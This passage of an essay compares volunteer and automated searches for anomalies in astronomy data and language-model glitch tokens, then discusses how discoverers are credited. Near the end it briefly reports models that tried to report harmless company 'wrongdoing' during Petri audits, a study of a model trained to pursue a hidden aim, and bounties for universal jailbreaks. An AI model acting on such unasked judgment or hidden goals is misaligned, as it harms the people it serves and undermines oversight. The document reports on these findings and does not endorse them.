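Setting this to 2 with n = 12 gives a p of about 0.14, which lowers the chance of a report only to 83%. But the correction assumes that the Voorwerp was a typical reported object, and it was bright, blue and unlike anything in the tutorial. A fainter oddity could easily have a p of 1%. Even with 38 viewers, Galaxy Zoo's average for each galaxy, the chance of a report would be about 32%. Raising it to 95% would take about 300 viewers.

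More viewers help because each one might notice something the others missed. If a program's fixed rule doesn't cover an object, the program will miss it on every run until someone changes the rule.

A project could measure p directly by planting oddities in its pictures and counting how many volunteers report them unprompted. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and volunteers might object to one, given the dispute over Galaxy Zoo's simulated nuclei in 2011.

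### Volunteers and a program on the same galaxies

The closest substitute is to give people and programs the same data. Mantha, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Citizen Scientists’ Eyes*, did this with pictures from a survey by the Subaru telescope in Hawaii. They trained a neural network on 250,000 pictures until it could produce realistic galaxy pictures of its own. For each real picture, their program then found the closest imitation the network could make. A poor imitation suggests that the picture is of a kind the network had seldom met. The anomaly score was

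score = 0.8 × image difference + 0.2 × feature difference

The image difference compares the two pictures pixel by pixel. The feature difference compares the patterns detected in each picture by a second network, which was trained to tell real pictures from imitations.

The team scored 1.5 million pictures and showed about 200,000 of them to volunteers. These were the 15,000 with the highest scores and 185,000 chosen at random from the rest. About 2,000 people saw the pictures sixteen at a time and were told to click on any galaxies that were "particularly interesting to you". At least ten people saw each picture.

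The share of viewers who clicked on a picture had no appreciable correlation with its anomaly score, partly because the program gave high scores to faults in the pictures. In one group of high-scoring pictures that volunteers had mostly passed over, more than 95% of the samples experts checked were artefacts, such as coloured streaks and saturated patches. The feature difference predicted people's choices better than the image difference, which had four times the weight in the score.

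Volunteers agreed most about common, easily visible objects such as mergers and rings. They agreed much less about gravitational lenses, in which one galaxy's gravity bends the light of another behind it into an arc. Mantha and colleagues wrote that "all it takes is one person who knows what a gravitational lens looks like". Keeping only the majority's choices would therefore have thrown away many of the more valuable pictures.

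Experience made some difference. The 305 volunteers who had already classified at least 100 galaxies on Galaxy Zoo made about 40% of the choices, and doubling the weight of their votes moved lenses up the ranking. One volunteer tagged six pictures as white dwarfs, the small, dense remains of stars, and the catalogues already listed one of the six as a white dwarf. The program placed all six far from the pictures that most people liked, so a search trained on popular choices would probably have skipped them.

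This study shows that people and the program sorted the pictures differently, and that people were much better at ignoring artefacts. It doesn't show which found more rare objects, because experts had not yet verified the volunteers' lenses and nobody knew how many existed in the pictures. The volunteers had also been told to look for interesting galaxies, so their clicks were part of the task, unlike van Arkel's observation.

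### What each side missed in the radio sky

A second comparison came closer to having a list of correct answers. *Finding radio transients with anomaly detection and active learning* (Andersson, Lintott and colleagues, 2024) used 8,874 light curves, graphs of an object's brightness over time, from the MeerKAT radio telescope in South Africa. The targets were transients and variables, sources that flare up, fade or flicker. Ten volunteers judged each curve. Alex Andersson then inspected the 381 that at least four volunteers had marked, and confirmed 168.

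The team gave the same curves to two standard programs that rank items by how unusual they are. The programs take lists of numbers as input, so the team tried several ways of converting each curve. One used over 40 statistics, and another described the curve as a combination of short wave shapes.

| Shortlist | Curves to check | Confirmed transients in it | Share of the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
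| Volunteers, at least 4 votes of 10 | 381 | 168 | 44% |
| Best program, top 10% of its ranking | 887 | about 87 | about 10% |
| Best program, top 30% of its ranking | 2,662 | about 153 | about 6% |

The volunteers' list was much shorter and purer, but it took nearly 89,000 judgements, while the programs needed less than ten minutes on a desktop computer. The table is also unfair to the programs because the volunteers' own finds are the answer key. The volunteers couldn't miss anything on it, and a real transient they overlooked counts against a program that ranked it highly.

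The paper's figures allow an estimate of how many transients the volunteers missed. Other studies had already identified 45 transients among these curves, and the volunteers picked out 26 of them, or 58%. The formula for two overlapping batches of reports, from the section on how observations reach an expert, gives 168 × 45 / 26, or about 290 transients in all. This estimate is rough, since the known ones may have been easier or harder to see than the rest, but it suggests that the answer key was far from complete.

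The volunteers and the program made different mistakes. The volunteers tended to miss weak signals and changes hard to see by eye, which the program ranked as highly as many of the volunteers' own finds. The program gave low ranks to some transients that most volunteers had recognised. Andersson and colleagues suggest running a program first and giving volunteers the curves it ranked low, but they also ask whether it is fair to make people search a large number of curves for the few remaining transients.

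The choice of statistics mattered more than the choice of program. Radio astronomers often use just two, one for how large the variation is and one for how unlikely it is to be chance. With these, the top tenth of the better program's list contained only 14% of the transients, hardly more than the 10% expected from a random order. With the longer list of statistics, the same program's top tenth contained 52%. The search with two statistics was just as much a designed search, and astronomers had named the class it was looking for decades earlier. It failed because those two statistics didn't separate the class from everything else in such a mixed set of observations.

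### A task with room for new answers

The National Science Foundation's record of *Through the Citizen Scientists' Eyes* reprints abstracts from two projects in which volunteers doing an assigned task also found things they hadn't been assigned to find.

Gravity Spy deals with noise in the LIGO detectors, which measure tiny ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes. Short bursts of noise, which physicists call glitches (they have nothing to do with glitch tokens), can hide or imitate a signal. The project works as a loop:

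1. A program sorts each glitch by its shape into one of the known classes.
2. Volunteers check the program's choices, starting with easy classes and moving on to harder ones as they gain experience.
3. Their answers become training examples for the program.
4. Volunteers can also mark a glitch as "None of the Above", collect others like it, and propose a new class.
5. If the scientists accept the class, it becomes another choice for volunteers and the program.

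A program that can only choose among known classes will misclassify a new kind of glitch. Gravity Spy's volunteers can decline to choose a known class, which Galaxy Zoo's six buttons in 2007 did not really allow, and they have tools for investigating the glitches that don't fit. The project reports that volunteers with suitable training and tools identify new features about as well as experts, but this is its own judgement, and its abstract gives no figure for how many proposals failed. The project has since begun giving volunteers data from sensors around the detectors so that they can also look for the causes of glitches.

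The other project, Active Asteroids, started in August 2021 and asked people to look for comet-like tails on objects that astronomers had taken for ordinary asteroids. About 8,300 volunteers examined some 430,000 images and found previously unknown activity on 15 objects and on one centaur, an icy body that orbits among the giant planets. The images also provided new information about objects already known to be active, including previously unseen activity in parts of their orbits, which the team had not anticipated.

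Kilonova Seekers, a Zooniverse project, compares new pictures of the sky with old ones to find the flash of colliding neutron stars. In 2025 astronomers described something else its volunteers had found, a star that had brightened about 2,500-fold as it drew gas from a companion.

### Searching 100 million pictures

Volunteers can't keep up with the largest archives. ESA's *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive* (2026) calls citizen science "no match" for collections of this size. *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts* (O'Ryan and Gómez, 2025), the work ESA was announcing, ranked every picture in two and a half days. Mantha and colleagues' volunteer project took about two months to get through 200,000 pictures. At that pace, the Hubble archive would take some 80 years.

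O'Ryan and Gómez didn't set out to find anomalies in general. They wanted more examples of edge-on protoplanetary disks, the dusty discs around young stars in which planets form. From the side these look like a hamburger or a butterfly, and astronomers knew of no more than about 25. The search went as follows:

1. They gave a program three pictures of such disks, along with ordinary pictures of galaxies, star fields and artefacts.
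2. The program learned from these and from a sample of unlabelled pictures, then listed the ones it considered most anomalous.
3. O'Ryan and Gómez looked at the top of the list, labelled what they saw, and trained the program again.
4. During these rounds they noticed merging galaxies, gravitational lenses and other oddities among the high scorers. They added these to the examples, which grew to 375 anomalies and 1,025 ordinary pictures.
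5. They ran the final version on the whole archive and kept the 5,000 highest scores. Many were repeats of the same object, which left 1,339.

The search was for a named class of object, with good examples and an enormous archive, but it found no new edge-on disks. The archive had almost none left to find, because such disks are rare in images taken through the filter used and telescopes seldom catch one by accident.

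It did find 629 mergers, 140 possible lenses, 35 galaxies losing their gas in long tails, and 43 objects that the researchers could not classify. Another 163 were ordinary galaxies. ESA's announcement gives more than 1,300 "true anomalies", but that includes most of the ordinary galaxies, and the total without them is 1,176. The paper also counts 810 objects as absent from the scientific literature. By its own table, about 750 remain without the ordinary galaxies, which is still many for a telescope whose pictures astronomers have studied for decades.

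The program even gave high scores to lensed quasars, in which gravity splits one quasar into several points of light, before it had been given any examples of them. All five in the final list were already in the literature. This is a sign that the program can pick out kinds of objects it wasn't trained to find, though it had learned what ordinary pictures look like, and four bright points around a galaxy stand out from those.

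Nobody checked pictures far down the ranking, so the number that the program missed is unknown. Some misses followed from how O'Ryan and Gómez prepared the pictures. This removed evidence that even a more sensitive program would have needed. They used a single filter, which lets through light from about 7,000 to 9,600 ångströms, and stored the result in shades of grey. The green oxygen line that made both Hanny's Voorwerp and the Green Peas stand out falls outside this range. Each picture was also only 7.5 arcseconds across, too small to show IC 2497 and the Voorwerp together.

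Astronomers are also using AI to search other archives. The Chandra X-ray Observatory's *Unearthing the Hidden Universe* (2026) lists recent results from AI searches of that telescope's data, including eruptions from the black holes at the centres of seven galaxies, which astronomers reported in 2024. It stresses that researchers choose the questions and verify the answers. Between those two steps in the Hubble search, researchers also noticed that a high-scoring picture showed something other than a disk and decided to keep it.

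### After the tokens had a name

Glitch tokens allow a fairly direct comparison between a find and the searches that followed it. Rumbelow and Watkins first found 73 tokens through their clustering work, about half of the 133 they had after testing the whole vocabulary. Land and Bartolo's automated search later confirmed 200 failures in GPT-J, which uses the same vocabulary, and covered 23 other models, more than two people could have checked by reading replies.

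The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the first list came from GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The class also had a name but no clear boundary, so deciding what to include on that list was a matter of personal judgement.

The automated searches disagree too. Wu and colleagues ran three of them on two Llama models and counted how many of the first tokens that each one picked were glitch tokens by their own test:

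| Model and number of tokens picked | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo's method | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first 1,000 | 25 | 664 | 568 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first 2,000 | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Llama 2 7B, first 1,000 | 61 | 100 | 319 |
| Llama 2 7B, first 2,000 | 126 | 186 | 532 |

Wu and colleagues built GlitchMiner, so the test may favour it. Even so, Land and Bartolo's method was ahead for the first 1,000 tokens in one model, though far behind in the other. That method ranks tokens by traces in the embeddings, which differ from model to model. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a fourth program, GlitchProber, which looks for unusual signals inside the model as it runs. Anyone using only one of these programs would miss many tokens that another would catch.

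The hand search also turned up patterns that a program would count as failures if it recorded only whether the model repeated each token. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat a glitch token that contains a shorter one, it sometimes stopped where the shorter one began. They also found that a GPT-3 model could answer a request for one glitch token with another that it would not repeat when asked directly. A request for "龍喚士" could produce " Dragonbound", while a request for " Dragonbound" always produced "Deity". They mapped these links for the first 80 or so tokens.

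So a designed search does better after somebody has named a class, provided it has a measurement that separates the class from everything else and data in which the class appears. The two-number radio search lacked the first, and the Hubble search for disks lacked the second. For glitch tokens, both were available from the start. Developers had their models' embeddings and could have tested at any time whether the models could repeat each token. But nobody had publicly asked whether such tokens existed, so nobody had published a search, and in February 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins could still describe them as "a previously undocumented failure mode".

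People also kept finding glitch tokens by hand after the detectors existed, as in the exploration of DeepSeek's models that Willison shared. Tang and colleagues' count of failures is far more complete than any a hobbyist could produce, but it covers only the three skills they chose to test.

### Automated searches for odd behaviour

Glitch tokens are easy to search for because a vocabulary is a finite list. But a model's possible conversations have no such limit, so the designers of an automated search have to choose where to look.

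A designed search can look for a specific habit. OpenAI's goblins and GPT-4o's flattery were both easy to measure once someone had pointed them out.

A broader approach uses one language model to explore another, as in Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and an AI agent then plays the user and any tools in a conversation with the model under test. Another model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and flattery, and people read the transcripts with the highest scores. In trials on 14 models, some tried to report a company's "wrongdoing" even when the act was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The tool can hold far more conversations than a person could, and the agent can follow up on whatever the model says. But the researcher still chooses the situations and the qualities to score, so an odd habit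 that fits none of them could score low and be missed, as a transient with the wrong statistics was in the radio data.

Anthropic has also measured how often such agents succeed, using the method that would determine p for Galaxy Zoo. In 2025 its researchers took a model that others had trained to pursue a hidden aim and asked an agent to identify the aim. A single agent succeeded in about 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

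Repeated attempts helped, as extra viewers do in the simple model. If the attempts were independent, at least one of ten would be correct 75% of the time. The combined rate was only 42%, probably because the agents tend to make the same mistakes and because someone still has to recognise the right answer among several wrong ones. The agents also knew that there was something to find. Van Arkel and the first people who asked a chatbot for a seahorse emoji did not, so even the combined rate is weak evidence of how often an agent would notice a behaviour that nobody had planted.

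## Who gets the credit?

Volunteers and forum users seldom decide who gets credit for a discovery. At Galaxy Zoo, the astronomers who wrote the papers chose the authors, and journal editors limited how many people they could thank.

### Authors, names and lists

Galaxy Zoo's papers credited volunteers in several ways:

| Volunteer | Contribution | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Hanny van Arkel | Asked about the blue cloud | Author of several papers; the object bears her first name |
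| Massimo Mezzoprete | Found overlapping galaxies and compiled their data | Fourth author of the catalogue |
| Richard Proctor | Built the website for the Voorwerpje search | Last of 11 authors |
| Lionel Pöffel | Wrote a database search that added 28 overlapping pairs | Named in the text of the catalogue |
| Ten Pea hunters | Collected and sorted Green Peas | Thanked by name |
| 585 people who helped with the overlapping galaxies | Mostly reported candidates | Names on a web page |

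Van Arkel is the fourth of 20 authors of the *Galaxy Zoo* discovery paper, ahead of the astronomers who took the spectra. She also co-authored other papers on the object, including *The History and Environment of a Faded Quasar*, on the Hubble images. The object got its name partly by accident. Keel says an English-speaking volunteer looked up the Dutch for "object" and chose "Voorwerp", which isn't the most usual translation. He writes that the team might now push for "van Arkel's object", but the name had already spread through the project's blog. Boyajian's Star, by contrast, is named after the professional who led the study, not the volunteers who flagged it, although one of those volunteers, Daryll LaCourse, is the paper's second author.

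The difference in credit between Mezzoprete and Pöffel is harder to explain by the kind of work they did, since both wrote code that the catalogue used. Mezzoprete wrote more of it and also found many of the pairs. Keel's explanation for making him an author is "fair is fair". The *Galaxy Zoo* catalogue gives Mezzoprete's affiliation only as Rome, Italy.

Professional astronomers sometimes shared credit with each other too. Radio astronomers published on the Voorwerp before its discovery paper came out, but they included several of the Galaxy Zoo team as co-authors. Keel says this meant the team wasn't really scooped.

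Thanking volunteers was harder when there were hundreds of them. Editors let Keel and colleagues thank 200 people by name in the paper on the Voorwerpjes but refused to print 585 names in the catalogue, so that list went online. The team knew some volunteers only by username. The project had more than 100,000 volunteers, and the first page of the 2009 discovery paper links to a list of them. Such a list treats everyone equally, but it doesn't show who did what, and the web page may disappear while the paper survives.

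Some volunteers also took part in the work that followed. When Lintott went to Kitt Peak to observe overlapping galaxies, he kept track of who had first posted each one so the team could notify them and perhaps send them a picture. The team flew van Arkel to Seattle in January 2011 for the press conference on the Hubble images. Jean Tate, a volunteer, managed the choice of targets for one of the two halves of the later Hubble programme, and in 2020 Keel expected Tate to soon be first author of a paper.

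Volunteer authorship remained rare. In *GZ papers*, a thread on Talk, JeanTate wrote that as of December 2013 only three volunteers, van Arkel, Proctor and Mezzoprete, had co-authored Galaxy Zoo papers. Four others had co-authored a paper from a related Zooniverse project. By then Galaxy Zoo had produced dozens of papers, and several hundred thousand people had taken part.

In all these cases, credit went to people who reported something. This is the only workable rule, because nobody can check who saw something without reporting it. It is a little unfair to the one other volunteer who asked about the Voorwerp before it became famous, whom Keel mentions but doesn't name.

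### The Peas Corps' refusal

The Green Peas paper has 17 authors, but none of the volunteers who had spent months collecting and defining the objects is among them. In his 2017 paper, Darch writes that the astronomers offered authorship to these volunteers, known as the Peas Corps, but they refused because they did not think their contributions deserved it.

The published record is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. Cardamone and colleagues thank the Peas Corps in a footnote and again at the end of the paper, where they separately thank Alice Sheppard for helping to gather information about the discovery. They don't mention an offer, but authors rarely record that somebody turned one down. When the team submitted the paper in April 2009, a reader of the project's blog brought up credit. In a reply quoted in Galaxy Zoo (2009), "Kevin", presumably Schawinski, pointed to the list of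 everyone who had agreed to be named and said that the paper thanked the Peas Corps individually. He didn't mention an offer either.

Darch counts twelve members, while the paper names ten. Two people may have preferred not to be named, or the group may never have had a fixed membership. Darch interviewed both astronomers and volunteers but doesn't say who told him about the refusal, and a dozen people are unlikely to have had exactly the same reason. The best support from a volunteer for Darch's account is Nowell's remark that he could never have begun to write the paper, though Nowell was describing what he could do, not turning down an offer.

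If the account is right, the volunteers held themselves to a higher standard for authorship than the team had applied to van Arkel. She became an author after asking a question, whereas the Pea hunters had collected hundreds of objects, written criteria and searched the database. Nowell seems to have thought of authorship as writing the paper, but many professional scientists are named as co-authors for contributing data or an instrument, without writing any of the text.

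The refusal had a drawback, because authors can correct a paper's account of the work. When Cardamone and colleagues describe how they chose their sample, they credit volunteers with noticing the Peas by eye and supplying about 100 examples. They don't mention FermatsBrother's query there, although part of their own colour test worked the same way. They may have arrived at the test independently, since it follows from the position of the oxygen line. But a reader of that passage would think the volunteers only looked at pictures. The acknowledgements also use real names, while the forum used nicknames, so readers can't easily tell which of the ten, if any, was FermatsBrother or starry nite.

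Volunteers who declined authorship once could still co-author later papers. Proctor, whom Cardamone and colleagues thank as a member of the Peas Corps, became a co-author of the Voorwerpje paper two years later. Elisabeth Baeten, another member, is one of the four co-authors JeanTate counted on the related project.

### What the rules require

The best-known rules for authorship come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, and many journals outside medicine use something similar. An author has to meet four conditions:

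1. Make a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. Draft the paper or review it critically.
3. Approve the final version.
4. Accept responsibility for the work, which includes making sure that somebody resolves any question about its accuracy.

The Pea hunters' work would probably meet the first condition. The committee also says that anyone who meets it should get the chance to meet the others, so that a research team can't exclude people by never showing them the draft. On this reading, the astronomers were right to offer authorship. A volunteer could reasonably decline because of the fourth condition. The estimated masses of the Peas depended heavily on assumptions about their stars, and an author would have had to help deal with any challenge to those estimates.

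These rules work much better for a group of ten than for a group of 585. In 2020 the ecologist Georgia Ward-Fear and three colleagues argued that journals' rules unfairly exclude people who collect the data that many studies depend on. They proposed letting a group of citizen scientists be listed as a co-author under the group's name.

Authorship shows who answers for a paper, and a group whose members have never read it can't answer for it. This is a serious objection to group authorship for hundreds of people. Editors could require one member to approve the text on behalf of the rest, but the others' authorship would then amount to an acknowledgement. Group authorship would have worked better for the Peas Corps, which had a name, about ten known members and a shared piece of work. It might also have suited people who felt they hadn't individually done enough, though nobody seems to have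 proposed it at the time.

### Why the league table went

Galaxy Zoo also had to decide how to credit classifications. When it launched in July 2007, its website ranked the volunteers who had classified the most galaxies. Darch (2017) says that the table listed 25 people and that the team removed it in October, while Darch (2014) describes a top ten that disappeared within two months of the launch. Both papers give the same main reasons for the removal.

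The ranking rewarded speed. Volunteers in it emailed the team to complain that others in the ranking couldn't possibly be classifying properly, and a team member recalled people "sending bogus clicks, writing robots". It also discouraged everyone else. By October a place in the ranking took tens of thousands of classifications, and people posted on the forum that this made smaller contributions look worthless. The project needed these smaller contributors, because if a few volunteers do most of the classifying, their personal habits can distort the results.

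Few volunteers seem to have missed the table once it was gone. At the end of July a team member had asked on the forum why people took part, and none of the more than 100 replies by October mentioned the table. The team switched to naming everybody who agreed to be named. When a talk or poster had room for only a few names, every volunteer had the same chance of appearing, regardless of how many galaxies they had classified.

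Darch adds that the team expected equal credit to produce more unexpected finds, because people who weren't racing would spend longer on each picture. This reasoning is plausible. Suppose a place on the table takes 30,000 classifications at five seconds each, or about 42 hours. Looking at every picture for two seconds longer would add nearly 17 hours, while stopping to post a question would add only a minute.

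The dates of the two most famous finds don't support the claim. Van Arkel posted her Pea on 12 August 2007 and her question about the blue smudge on 13 August, when the table was still on the site. Volunteers did most of their work on the Peas after the table was removed, but that work took place on the forum and had little to do with how fast anyone classified. Nobody appears to have compared how many oddities people reported before and after the removal.

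Volunteers also received equal credit only for the assigned task. Anybody who classified a galaxy could appear on the same list, but a volunteer who found something remarkable could become an author, travel to a press conference and be the heroine of a comic. The project benefited from this inequality. Team members told Darch that news of a discovery brought in a surge of new volunteers.

### How forum posts enter the record

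Rumbelow and Watkins published their discovery of glitch tokens themselves in a forum post, so their credit depended on whether researchers would cite the post, not on a professional adding them to a paper.

Land and Bartolo cite Rumbelow and Watkins' post in *Fishing for Magikarp*, a peer-reviewed 2024 conference paper named after the most famous glitch token. The training programme where Rumbelow and Watkins had worked now lists the post among its research, with an abstract and a count of 18 citations, as it would a paper. In 2026 Tang and colleagues went further and relied on forum posts and a bug report for their claims about current closed models. A citation credits the finder, but it doesn't mean that anyone has checked the claim.

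Citing a post credits the people who wrote it but usually not the people who commented. To find out who traced the strings to their sources, or who explained the clustering, readers have to go through the comments. Watkins credited some commenters, including nostalgebraist, by name in his later posts.

Many of these names are pseudonyms, which has made it less hard to get credit than one might expect. Rumbelow and Watkins credit janus in their summary for the remark that OpenAI's instruction-trained models were "particularly deranged" when given these tokens. A 2023 *Nature* paper on role play in language models, by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, cites "Simulators" under the name Janus. People can build up credit under a pseudonym as long as they keep using it, but they can't easily use that credit to get a job without giving up the pseudonym. Readers also can't check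 them for conflicts of interest.

The best-known name associated with glitch tokens, SolidGoldMagikarp, belongs to a Reddit user who liked to count and had no part in discovering them.

### Who noticed the token first?

Others had written about " SolidGoldMagikarp" in public before Rumbelow and Watkins did. On 2 February 2023, three days before their post, somebody in an online exchange called it a favourite token, noted that it had been a single token since GPT-2, and credited the account @nabla_theta. Someone in the exchange also suggested trying to get GPT-3 to repeat it, and one participant was already using such tokens to tell related models apart.

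This makes it hard to say who found the token first. Rumbelow and Watkins came across it in January, before the exchange, but nobody has published the date when @nabla_theta or the others noticed it. There was also more than one thing to discover, since a look through the vocabulary is enough to show that a username has its own token, but it takes an experiment to show that a model can't repeat it.

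Rumbelow and Watkins's claim that nobody had documented the failure before was slightly too strong for that one token. They still deserve most of the credit because they tested the whole vocabulary and published the list. Similarly, van Arkel's thread about the Peas mattered more than Pat's earlier post.

### What companies say when they fix a fault

Companies have no tradition of naming the users who noticed a fault that the company then fixed. In its first statement on GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up but named nobody. This was reasonable because thousands of people had complained within days and no one could say who was first. Its account of the goblins, published in April 2026, mentions users and a safety researcher, again without names. When ChatGPT stopped stumbling over the 2023 glitch tokens, OpenAI doesn't appear to have said anything publicly about the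 cause or who had found it.

Computer security has clearer customs for crediting finders. Public databases of software weaknesses have a place for the finder's name, and companies often pay for reports. Twitter tried something similar for bias in 2021. A few months after publishing its measurements of the cropping program, it held a public contest to find other harms the program caused. Bogdan Kulynych, then a doctoral student, won $3,500 for showing that the program favoured faces that were slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned.

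AI companies have since paid much larger sums, but for a narrower kind of flaw. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a prompt that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on subjects such as biological weapons. Applicants already know what they are looking for, so these rewards don't help a user who notices that a chatbot keeps mentioning goblins. OpenAI also required participants in its biology programme to keep their findings confidential. That makes sense for a method of getting dangerous information, but it means that winners can't publish their discoveries.
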